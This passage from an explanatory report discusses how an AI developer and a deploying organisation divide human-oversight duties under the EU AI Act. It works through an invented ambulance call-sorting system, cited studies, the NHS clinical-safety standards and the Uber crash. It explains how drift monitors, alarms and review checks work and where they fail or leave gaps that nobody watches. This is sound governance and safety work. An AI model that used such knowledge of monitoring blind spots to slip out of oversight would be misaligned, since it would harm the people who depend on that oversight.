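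Laux and Ruschemeier propose a reading of the Act that would narrow this gap. Since automation bias is important enough to be named in Article 14, they argue, the competence and training required by Article 26 should include awareness of it, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They call this reading plausible, but a deployer could reasonably object that the legislators chose to put the duty in only one of the two articles. A customer is safest assuming that the duty applies, since most of the measures are sensible anyway.

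Making people aware of automation bias is also a limited goal, because they may remain just as biased after reading a warning in the manual. Other measures, such as shorter shifts, may reduce the bias without raising awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do no more than include a warning. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that providers have to find out whether their measures work.

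Measures against automation bias can make people distrust a system too much. If dispatchers became so suspicious of the sorter that they raised one in ten unflagged calls to top priority, the number of top-priority calls would rise from 57 to about 91 a day. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act gives providers an incentive to encourage such overcorrection, because Article 14 mentions excessive trust but not excessive distrust. The harm would fall on the ambulance service, which would have fewer ambulances available, and on the patients waiting for them.

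Enforcement is another weakness, because a regulator would have to show that an overseer was not aware of a tendency, which is a fact about someone's state of mind. One wrong decision proves little, since the dispatcher may have misjudged a difficult call. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. If the records show that a dispatcher accepted 40 proposals in a row within two seconds each, an expert can infer something about the dispatcher's attention. The service can supply that evidence only if somebody arranged to record the times, and when the developer supplies only the main system, the customer may have to ask for this before the sale.

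They want the standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the duty is updated as the evidence changes. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally may be the best method, but they doubt that the standards bodies would require anything so costly for every high-risk system. The draft standard now has a heading on testing for automation bias, so the bodies have at least taken up the subject, but the heading alone does not establish who must test or how.

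### What is hard to test about human oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight meets the legal requirements. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can observe whether people detect and correct wrong outputs. This position paper sets out the difficulties and reports no experiment of its own.

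Checklists are easy to use, but an organisation can satisfy one without preventing any harm. The invented ambulance service could truthfully confirm that it has warned its dispatchers about automation bias, trained them on the sorter's limits and given them a stop button. None of these answers would show that its daily review covers only flagged calls. A longer list might include a question about this, but Langer and colleagues note that such a list has no natural end. It could also cover the skills of each overseer or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often anyone should repeat the check.

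An experiment could test for automation bias more directly. The service could take 40 old life-threatening calls and ask each dispatcher to assign each a priority from the notes. The screen would propose a priority that is deliberately too low for 20 of the calls and show no proposal for the other 20. Half the dispatchers would get the two sets the other way round, so that a difference between the sets could not distort the result. Suppose the dispatchers on average give the top priority to 18 of the 20 calls without a proposal, but only to 12 of the 20 with a misleading one. The two calls they miss without a proposal are probably just difficult, but the six additional misses with a misleading proposal suggest automation bias.

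At 4 minutes a call, this test takes each dispatcher about 2.7 hours, and somebody has to design it and interpret the results. It may also make the dispatchers look better than they are. They know they are being tested, and they see one emergency after another, whereas in normal work they might go days without seeing a dangerous error. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not apply in another. A developer that tests its product with dispatchers in a quiet city therefore cannot promise the same result in a busy rural control room. Somebody also has to decide whether to test again after software updates or when new staff join.

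Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Understanding a system's limits and being aware of a bias are psychological states, so researchers have to decide what would count as evidence of them. Other requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the provider's rule. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and the overseer has to follow discrimination law, not the provider's formula. Testing is easier for the ambulance service because it usually learns how ill the patient was.

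Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choices after the event. Uncertainty could also discourage small firms from using AI. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But the service's checklist results for the call sorter were clear and still missed the problem, which suggests a different trigger for experiments. Where one error can kill, the customer should run at least a small test with its own staff whatever the checklist shows, and the developer should supply the test cases.

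### A precedent in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) has divided safety work between makers and users of health software since 2009. Its two paired standards are DCB0129, for the manufacturer, and DCB0160, for the organisation that deploys the product. They cover risks to patients in general, not only weak human oversight, but the exchange of information between the two parties closely resembles what the call sorter needs.

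NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the steps for general practices. The manufacturer first considers how each function of the product could harm a patient and records the hazards and controls in a hazard log. It then writes a clinical safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe. The practice must understand that assessment, re-evaluate the risks in its own setting and write its own assessment. Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk, to take responsibility for the process. A small practice may have nobody suitable and need to ask its commissioning organisation for advice.

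Some of the manufacturer's controls only work if the customer carries them out. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, calls these transferred risk control measures and says the manufacturer must tell the customer about them. The customer also has a right to the manufacturer's safety case report. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to disclose the remaining risks but not the analysis behind them.

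If the invented ambulance service were in England and the standards applied to its sorter, the developer's report would list the missed emergency as a hazard and the check on unflagged calls as a transferred control. The service would then have to decide whether it could spare 2.3 hours a day and consider the valley's word for chest pain as a local risk. Neither party could assume the other had dealt with the missed calls, because both sets of documents would list them.

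According to Shahidipour, the standards do not apply to software inside a physical device such as an insulin pump, or to stand-alone medical software that is not part of a health IT system. A sorter built into the control room's call-handling system would probably be covered, but one that ran separately and counted as a medical device might not be.

The 2018 versions of both standards remain in force. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the directory entry for DCB0160, lists it as "Active", and NHS England gives DCB0129 the same status. A review is under way, and its public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) calls the standards mandatory, but in its supporting information NHS England explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which normally allows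 some departure from a standard for a good reason. Recent changes in the law allow a stricter duty to comply, including for IT suppliers, and future versions of the standards are likely to impose it.

NHS England credits the standards with helping organisations introduce patient records and other systems safely, and says thousands of clinical safety officers have trained under them. It gives no figures on how much harm the standards have prevented. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 supported mandatory requirements, but participants considered the means of enforcing them insufficient and named AI governance as a gap. In its consultation, NHS England asks whether the standards should extend to third-party integration and to accountability for risks that pass between systems, and whether the guidance should cover AI. The English experience therefore shows that two organisations can routinely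 divide and document this work, but it gives little evidence of how well the division works with AI.

### Whether the reviewer takes the blame for the design

This division leaves the customer's employee with the last decision on every call. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies people's work with automated systems, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The Uber case fits this description because the safety driver alone carried liability for a death.

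Somebody has to judge each individual case, and only the customer can do it, because the developer does not hear the caller. The dispatcher may notice that a man who describes mild discomfort can hardly finish his sentences, or may recognise the local word for chest pain. A developer that tried to take over these decisions from a distance would make them worse. Dispatchers can also deserve criticism. For example, if the notes state plainly that the patient is not breathing, accepting the lowest priority is a serious error, even if the system proposed it.

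This is a good reason to give the dispatcher the decision, but it does not justify making the dispatcher answer for the sorter's error rate. At one miss a day, the sorter will rank about 365 life-threatening calls too low each year in the smaller control room alone. Both organisations could have calculated that total before the first shift from the developer's test results and the service's own call numbers, even though nobody could predict who would be on duty for each call. They either chose to accept the number or failed to work it out. Even excellent dispatchers would fail to catch some of those errors, and an inquiry that examined each death separately might find a different careless employee every time and never consider the design.

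The two organisations can make this less likely by keeping evidence of what the dispatcher could have known. The developer should keep the test results it had when it sold the system and a record of what it told the customer. The service should record what the screen showed, how long the dispatcher had and how many other calls were waiting. It should also look at errors across all dispatchers before disciplining one. If most of them accept the same kind of wrong proposal, the fault probably lies in the screen, the training or the workload, and replacing one dispatcher will not correct it.

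## Dividing oversight when the developer adds supporting tools

Supporting tools that the developer delivers with the main system can give the customer information that no manual contains, such as how the system performed yesterday. But somebody has to monitor the tools, choose their settings, respond to alarms and check that a tool reporting no problems is still running.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Its *Article 12* requires logs that support both the provider's monitoring after the sale and the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. Neither article specifies which organisation watches a particular screen.

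### Five kinds of tool

A drift monitor compares a system's recent inputs or results with those from an earlier period to reveal gradual change, or drift. An alarm signals as soon as a measurement crosses a limit. An explanation display shows what an output is based on. An output filter holds back outputs that break certain rules. A log viewer lets people search the stored records.

In the invented ambulance service, the developer supplies all five. The drift monitor tracks the share of life-threatening calls that the sorter flags, and the alarm sounds when the sorter has proposed no top priority for some time. The display highlights the words that led to a priority. The filter blocks the lowest priority if the notes mention a danger sign on a list, and the log viewer shows each proposal next to the dispatcher's decision. The two organisations could divide the work like this:

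| Tool | Who sets the limits | Who watches | Who acts | Who checks the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift monitor | The developer proposes a limit and the service approves it | The shift supervisor and a named engineer at the developer | The service restricts or stops use; the developer finds and repairs the fault | The developer runs it on stored data with a known fall; the service checks that outcomes reach it |
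| Alarm | The service, within a range the developer recommends | The shift supervisor | The supervisor switches the room to manual sorting | The service sets off a test alarm every month |
| Explanation display | The developer decides how much it highlights | The dispatcher | The dispatcher accepts or changes the priority | The developer tests whether the highlighted words really affected the priority; the service tests whether dispatchers find more errors |
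| Output filter | The developer drafts the list of danger signs; the service's clinicians correct and approve it | The supervisor reviews blocked proposals | The dispatcher sets the priority | Both run test calls after every update |
| Log viewer | Both agree what to record and for how long | The service's reviewer | The reviewer corrects procedures and reports faults | The service compares a sample with its own call records |

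Setting a limit takes knowledge from both the developer and the service. The smaller control room gets 57 top-priority proposals a day, or one every 25 minutes on average. If these proposals arrived at random at the same rate day and night, an alarm that sounded after two hours without one would go off about every other day while the sorter was working normally. A three-hour limit would reduce this to about once every three weeks, but the room takes two or three life-threatening calls in that time, and a broken sorter would flag none of them. The developer can supply this calculation. The service knows how quiet its nights are and how many false alarms its supervisors will tolerate before they turn the sound down.

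The monthly test matters because an alarm that has lost its connection is as quiet as one with nothing to report.

### Specifying the drift monitor

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting such arrangements. It separates the work done with an AI system from the oversight of that work, and divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with patterns over days or weeks, and compliance oversight with enforcing legal and contractual duties. In the invented example, the dispatchers carry out real-time oversight, while the drift monitor supports systemic oversight.

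For each tool, the template asks for its properties, functions, failure modes, interfaces with the AI system and signals to people. The purpose belongs under a separate heading, the oversight task, so anyone who fills in the template has to decide what the oversight is for before describing the software. For the invented drift monitor, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | The drift monitor in the invented ambulance service |
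|---|---|
| Purpose | Reveal a fall in the share of life-threatening calls that the sorter flags |
| Properties | Covers one control room; works on totals, not on single calls |
| Functions | Matches each call that ambulance crews confirm as life-threatening with the sorter's original proposal, counts the misses and compares them with the 5% in the developer's tests |
| Interfaces | Reads proposals from the sorter's log and outcomes from the service's patient records |
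| Signals | A daily report to the supervisor and the developer's engineer; an alert when misses reach the limit |
| Failure modes | Outcomes arrive late or not at all; outcomes cover only flagged calls; an average hides a fault that affects one valley; an update changes what the log records |

The template also covers the people who oversee the system, including their skills, authority and duties. It has no entry for whoever checks that a tool works, so the two organisations should add one.

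Gaube and colleagues developed the template at a research seminar in 2025. Working in small teams, they filled it in themselves for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. This is some evidence that experts find the entries usable, but it does not show that organisations with a completed template catch more errors. The failure modes listed in the completed templates are still a useful starting point for a buyer. For example, scans may never reach the AI server in the radiology case, and a warning may fail because of a flat battery in the insulin case.

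### How quickly the monitor can reveal a fall

Suppose the invented service updates its call-handling software, and the sorter begins to flag only 80% of life-threatening calls instead of 95%. At the smaller control room, the sorter then misses 4 emergencies a day instead of 1. A few bad days can also happen by chance, so the monitor needs enough confirmed calls to distinguish a real decline from chance.

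How many it needs depends on two choices. Here the service accepts a 5% chance of a false alert when nothing has changed, and wants a 90% chance of an alert if the rate really has fallen to 80%. The test is one-sided because only a fall matters. A standard formula, which approximates the results with a normal distribution, gives the number of confirmed life-threatening calls, n:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 1.282 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.80)]² ≈ 34

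The values 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance at each rate. The divisor is the size of the fall, so a smaller fall would take many more calls to detect.

If the ambulance crews return the outcomes of all 20 life-threatening calls a day, the monitor collects the 34 it needs in under two days, during which the sorter misses about 7 emergencies. If they return only 2 outcomes a day, the same software takes 17 days, during which the sorter misses about 68 emergencies, 51 more than usual for that period. Better statistics might save a few days, but they cannot make up for missing outcomes, so the developer's tool can work only as fast as the customer supplies them.

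The formula is rough when misses are this rare. An exact calculation requires 38 calls, with an alert at five or more misses. Collecting 38 outcomes takes 19 days at 2 a day. At 20 a day, the service would test about 190 batches of 38 calls a year and get about eight false alerts. Raising the alert threshold to six misses would cut false alerts to about two a year, but the first batch after a real fall would trigger an alert only 80% of the time. The service's staff have to investigate each alert, so the service should choose the threshold, using figures from the developer.

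A monitor can also look for changes without waiting for outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests for shifts in a system's input data and for worse performance, and identifies the shortage of confirmed outcomes as an obstacle. In the invented control room, the fall to 80% would reduce flagged calls from 57 a day to 54, while chance alone typically moves that number by about 7. With the same error rates as before, a monitor that only counted flags would need about 18,000 calls, or 46 days, to detect the fall. Checking the notes might be much faster. If the update had started cutting them off after 50 characters, their average length would drop on the first day, but somebody would still have to find out whether this made the sorter miss more emergencies.

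If outcomes come back only for flagged calls, every missed emergency stays hidden, as it does in the daily review of flagged calls, and the monitor will always show a detection rate of 100%. Even when every outcome comes back, small groups take longer to test. If 2 of the 20 daily emergencies come from the valley with its own word for chest pain, a separate test for the valley takes 17 days.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, but describes the data as information that "may be provided by deployers". Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant". Neither article sets a number of outcomes or a deadline for returning them, so the developer should state how many the monitor needs and the service should state how many it can return. The European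 Commission must issue guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation display is meant to help people recognise wrong outputs, but it can also make those outputs more persuasive. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Some had help from a second AI system, which searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

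The researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, while the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The main comparison used 280 difficult sentences, on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
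| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | No significant gain | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were most accurate when it was right, but they also repeated its mistakes.

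The benefit did not last into a later round, which had about 471 people in each group. By then participants had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate than without help.

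Ambulance dispatchers work in very different conditions from the online participants, who took about four minutes over each sentence and often encountered errors. A dispatcher has a caller on the line and may go several shifts without encountering a dangerous error. The experiment therefore can't be used to predict how well the invented display would work, but it does give the developer a good reason to test a version that highlights words in the notes without presenting an argument for a priority, and to repeat the test after dispatchers have used it for some months.

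Staff approval is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how people check the work of AI agents. With an existing display that listed the agent's steps at length, people missed small but important errors. A new design that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A customer that asked only whether its staff liked the new display could mistake their confidence for accuracy.

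Experts miss many errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Most kept their own ratings whether the AI was right or wrong, changing them in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. This limits both the harm from bad outputs and the benefit from good ones.

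All three studies concern displays that people read, so they offer little evidence about alarms.

### When the customer mistakes the tool for the oversight

A tool that works well can lead the customer to stop doing its own part. Suppose the invented drift monitor runs for six months without an alert. A manager decides that the daily check of unflagged calls is now unnecessary and drops it, saving 2.3 staff hours a day. The supervisor who received the monitor's reports then changes jobs, and the reports keep going to an address nobody reads, so nobody would act on an alert.

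Sterz and colleagues require an effective overseer to have causal power over the system, so a person who can only observe it does not qualify. A monitoring tool whose output nobody reads achieves even less. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat people as a necessary part of oversight and technology as an optional one.

Even a tool that catches every error of the kinds it can detect will miss other kinds. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the main US food-assistance programme, using an AI system that flags possible errors. When the simulated system flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 met it by adding ordinary review of other cases. When the system flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 met the target by reviewing only flagged cases and 25 by adding ordinary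 review. These results depend on assumed rates rather than observations of real reviewers, but they illustrate why the ambulance service should keep its random check of unflagged calls after it installs the monitor.

An ignored alert can also create a legal problem. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 26, a deployer must report a risk and suspend use once it has reason to consider that normal use may present one. An unread alert could later be evidence that the invented service had such a reason. Before accepting any tool, the customer should therefore name the person who receives its alerts, a substitute for when that person is away, and the action each may take without asking permission.

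### When the tool and the main system share a fault

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. A supporting tool from the main system's developer may fail on the same cases as that system, because the developer may have built both from the same data and assumptions.

In the invented service, suppose the output filter caught 80% of the sorter's misses in the developer's tests. Now a new drug reaches the area, callers use a street name for it, and the sorter's detection rate falls to 80%. Of the 4 emergencies it misses each day, 3 involve the drug. The developer compiled the filter's list of danger signs from the old calls it had used to train the sorter, and the street name is in neither. The filter therefore catches none of the 3 drug cases, and on average about 3.2 missed emergencies a day still reach the dispatchers. Fewer than one a day would do so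 if the filter still caught 80% of all misses, which is the rate still given in the developer's test report.

Having people decide some of an AI system's cases can improve accuracy only if they make different mistakes from the AI, as Jain and colleagues' experiment illustrates. On the 280 difficult sentences, their AI system was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those cases and the AI decide the rest raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the people also saw search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

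The measurements can also be wrong. The drift monitor reads the sorter's log. If an update caused the log to store the dispatcher's final priority instead of the sorter's proposal, the monitor would count every miss that a dispatcher had corrected as a success. The reported detection rate would rise, but it would no longer measure the sorter's own performance.

Having one developer make both the system and its tools also has advantages. The developer knows how its system tends to fail and can give its tools access to internal values that outsiders cannot see. Buying the filter from another company might reduce the risk of shared errors, but it would add another supplier. The service can get some independence more easily if its clinicians add the valley's word for chest pain and new street names to the filter's list. Its reviewer can also compare a few dozen logged proposals each month with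 screenshots or notes taken at the time. The developer should tell the service which data and components the tools share with the sorter.

### When each side thinks the other is watching

A developer that runs the monitor itself can compare data from many customers and may recognise a fault before any of them. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a sensible division for health care, in which developers track drift and technical stability while the organisations that adopt a product check whether it is safe in their clinical work. But these tasks overlap. A rise in missed emergencies, for example, is both drift and a safety problem in the control room, so each organisation may leave it to the other.

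When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they wrote down the roles and decision thresholds and found that responsibility could become diffuse between two formally appointed overseers. Two separate organisations are even less likely to notice that nobody is responsible for a task.

In the invented service, the connection that carries patient outcomes to the developer fails on a Friday evening. The monitor receives no new confirmed calls, so it finds no misses and sends no alert. The supervisor takes the lack of alerts to mean that the sorter is working well. The control room is open 168 hours a week, but the developer's engineers work only 40, so they do not look at the monitor until Monday. Each side's belief about the other is reasonable, but nobody checks the sorter for more than two days.

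A daily report would have exposed the problem if it gave the number of outcomes received as well as the number of misses. Having no misses among 20 confirmed calls is reassuring, but the supervisor should have instructions to telephone the developer if there are no confirmed calls or if no report arrives by a fixed time. For nights and weekends, either the developer provides an engineer on call or both sides accept in writing that only the control room is watching.

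They also need to decide who can stop the sorter. The developer may be able to switch it off remotely, but it does not know whether enough dispatchers are on duty to sort calls by hand. The supervisor does, so the supervisor should normally decide. The developer needs a phone number that somebody in the control room will answer at any hour, in case it finds a dangerous fault.

### Privacy limits on remote monitoring

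The notes of an emergency call describe a person's health and often give a name and address, so a developer that wants to monitor live use cannot simply copy everything. Standard Intelligence notes in a commercial guide that the provider must monitor the system, while the deployer often holds the data needed to do so. According to the guide, monitoring must also follow two principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law: collect no more personal data than the purpose requires, and keep them no longer than necessary.

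The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. When the GDPR requires deployers to carry out a data protection impact assessment, they must use the provider's instructions to do so. The provider's monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data from law-enforcement authorities, so a developer that supplies the police may have to oversee its product with much less information.

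Detecting drift takes very little personal data. On a normal day, the invented monitor needs only two numbers from the smaller control room, the 20 confirmed emergencies and the 19 of those that the sorter flagged. The monitor could run on the service's own machines and send the developer those totals without any notes. Totals for small areas are more sensitive. If a report shows one missed emergency in a village where one person died that day, neighbours could work out who it was. Weekly totals would protect residents better, but the developer would learn of a local fault later.

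Finding the cause of a fall usually requires the notes themselves. The service could remove names and addresses before sharing them, although an unusual accident may still identify the patient. It could also let the developer's engineer read selected notes on the service's premises, or run the developer's tests on its own machines and return only the results. The developer should not treat permission to use notes for monitoring the present sorter as permission to train the next version on them, because the two purposes are different.

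The logs also contain data about the dispatchers, such as how quickly each one accepts a proposal. The developer needs those times to study automation bias, but it does not need the dispatchers' names.

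## Dividing oversight when the customer adds third-party components

A customer that connects another company's component to the main system becomes the integrator and has to check whether the parts work together. It is usually the only party that knows the whole combined system.

The invented ambulance service now wants to replace dispatchers' typed notes with transcripts from another firm's speech-to-text software, so that dispatchers can concentrate on the caller. The developer measured the sorter's 95% detection rate on typed notes. Where a dispatcher writes "chest pain, sweating, 58", a transcript contains two people interrupting each other and half a minute about the address. The sorter may do just as well with transcripts, but the developer's test results don't cover the system the service would be running.

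A system can perform badly even if each of its components tests well. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that companies may evaluate components against different criteria, and that a statistical guarantee may fail once a company combines one system with another. Suppose the transcription firm advertises that its software gets 97% of words right. A 200-word call would then contain about six errors. They may be harmless, but one could be a missing "not" before "breathing". The firm doesn't know which words affect the sorter's output, and the developer doesn't know which words the software tends to get wrong.

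The new component also weakens the service's existing checks. Until now, a reviewer has reread the notes of about 34 unflagged calls a day. A transcript that misled the sorter can mislead the reviewer in the same way, so the reviewer has to listen to the recordings instead. Each recording takes 6 minutes, which brings the daily total to 3.4 hours instead of 2.3. The developer's advice to look first at notes shorter than ten words becomes useless, since hardly any transcript is that short. The dispatcher still hears the caller and can notice an error in the transcript, but only if the screen displays the transcript and the dispatcher has time to read it.

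### What the customer does, in order

1. Tell the developer. The service asks whether the sorter can read transcripts and whether another customer has tried it. It also asks whether the developer foresaw this change, because an unforeseen one could make the service the provider.
2. Check the instructions for use. If they specify typed notes, a service that used transcripts would no longer be following them, as a deployer must.
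3. Test the whole assembly before it goes live, on the service's own calls.
4. Record the versions of the sorter and the transcription software, their settings, the software that connects them and the telephone system, together with the test results for that combination.
5. Test again after any party's update, including the customer's own.

The service should talk to the developer before paying for the software. The developer may refuse to support the combination, or may already know that the sorter ignores everything after the first 100 words. In that case, the sorter would miss the part of most calls where the caller describes the symptoms, and the service could learn this in one conversation instead of a month of testing.

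### What 190 and 186 out of 200 can prove

The invented service tests the sorter on 200 stored calls that ambulance crews confirmed as life-threatening. It has the recording and the dispatcher's notes for each call. The sorter detects 190 of these emergencies (95%) from the notes and 186 (93%) from the transcripts.

The test doesn't show whether the fall is real. A manager who wants the software could call it normal variation, and a dispatcher who distrusts the software could say that four people would have waited too long, but the test supports neither of them. If the fall is real, the smaller control room, which gets 20 life-threatening calls a day, will miss about 146 more of them a year.

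Because the sorter read the same calls twice, the evidence lies in the calls whose result changed. Suppose they were distributed like this:

| Life-threatening calls (invented figures) | Found from the transcript | Missed from the transcript | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found from the notes | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| Missed from the notes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

Sixteen calls changed, 10 for the worse and 6 for the better. If transcripts and notes were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 10 of the 16 being for the worse would be about 23% (McNemar's test). Even the most one-sided pattern that fits the totals, with 4 emergencies newly missed and none newly found, would have a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%.

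This does not show that the transcripts are safe. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in the detection rate is

(6 − 10) ÷ 200 ± 1.96 × √(16 − 4² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ −2% ± 3.9%.

The true change could therefore range from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 2. For the smaller control room, that means anywhere from roughly one more missed emergency a day to one fewer every two or three days.

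### A sensible acceptance rule

If the service accepts the software unless a test proves it harmful, a small test makes acceptance more likely because it is less likely to detect harm. The service should instead use a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a limit the service sets in advance.

Suppose the service's clinicians set the limit at 3 percentage points. As with the drift monitor, they accept a 5% risk of a wrong decision, here passing software that really loses 3 points. They want a 90% chance of passing software that loses nothing. If 8% of results change, as in the small test, the number of life-threatening calls they need is approximately

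n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.08 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 760.

The two control rooms together take 100 life-threatening calls a day, so the service needs about eight days of recordings with confirmed outcomes. About 61 results would change, and the software would pass if the sorter missed no more than 9 additional emergencies overall. The 200-call test could not have met this standard because, with 16 changed results, the service could not have ruled out a loss of 3 points even if the sorter had found 190 emergencies both times.

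Setting the limit is a clinical judgement. A loss of 3 points would mean 219 more missed emergencies a year in the smaller control room, which the clinicians may find unacceptable however much time the dispatchers save. A limit of 1 point would require almost 6,900 calls, or more than two months of recordings. If transcription is not worth that effort, the service can keep the typed notes.

A clinician should also listen to every newly missed call. If several have the same cause, such as a dropped "not", the service should wait for a repair even if the software passed on its totals. About 76 of the 760 calls would come from the valley with its own word for chest pain. That is too few to rule out a small rise in misses, but if the sorter missed one in five of them instead of one in twenty, the reviewer would see about 15 misses instead of 4.

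The service also has to include calls that are not life-threatening in its tests. If the sorter flagged 15% of these instead of 10%, the smaller control room would get 19 more calls a day wrongly marked as top priority. Somebody should also disconnect the transcription software in the middle of a test call. A sorter that receives an empty transcript should report that it has no information, but one built for typed notes might treat the empty transcript as a sign that nothing is wrong.

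Stored recordings can't show whether a transcript arrives quickly enough to be useful. To test this, the service can run the new combination in the background for a few weeks while the dispatchers keep typing notes and see only the usual proposals.

### Testing again after updates

The transcription firm runs its software on its own servers, so it can change the software without the service noticing. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as normal for software offered as an online service, because the supplier keeps control of it and continues to revise it after customers have built it into their products. Version numbers help only if the firm publishes them. The service can also send the same 20 recordings through the software every morning and compare the transcripts with the previous day's. Some software's output varies slightly from run to run, so the service first has to learn how much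 variation is normal.

Suppose the developer updates the sorter four times a year, the transcription firm updates its software every month, and the service changes its telephone system twice. That makes 18 tests a year. Replaying 760 recordings takes mostly computer time. If a clinician spends 4 minutes on each of 61 changed results, each test takes about 4 hours of staff time, and all 18 take about 73 hours a year. Many updates will change far fewer results.

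Each test should compare the new combination with the original results from typed notes. If the service compared it only with the previous version, five updates that each lowered the detection rate by one percentage point could all pass. The recordings will also become outdated as new drugs and slang appear. Recent calls will have no typed notes, so the service will have to measure the detection rate on those calls from the outcomes that the crews confirm.

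### A component that switched off the car's own brakes

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had bought Volvo cars and installed its own experimental driving system in them, so it was in the position of a customer who integrates parts, although the added component was its own. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, described how Uber's system interacted with Volvo's in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

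The Volvo had a factory system that warned of a collision and braked automatically, including for pedestrians. The car deactivated this system whenever Uber's driving system was active. Volvo had enabled Uber to set up the car this way. Both companies said the reason was partly that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. They also said the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

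Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it could no longer brake hard enough to avoid her. Uber had designed the system not to apply emergency braking when that would only reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator to take over. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

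Volvo later simulated how its own system would have reacted, with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results probably overstate how well the system would have performed, because Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady pace. Still, the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of safety without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while Uber's system was driving, so the incompatibility could be fixed.

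The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention. But it also named several failures by Uber as contributing causes, including inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the loss of attention that comes with supervising a machine that usually works.

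Uber had once put two operators in each car, but later cut this to one. According to the NTSB, the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed another layer of safety. Uber could check afterwards how its operators had behaved, but rarely did. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in automated mode since her training. She had never been reprimanded and had earned a performance reward, but this may only mean that nobody had checked her behavior. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor attentiveness in real time.

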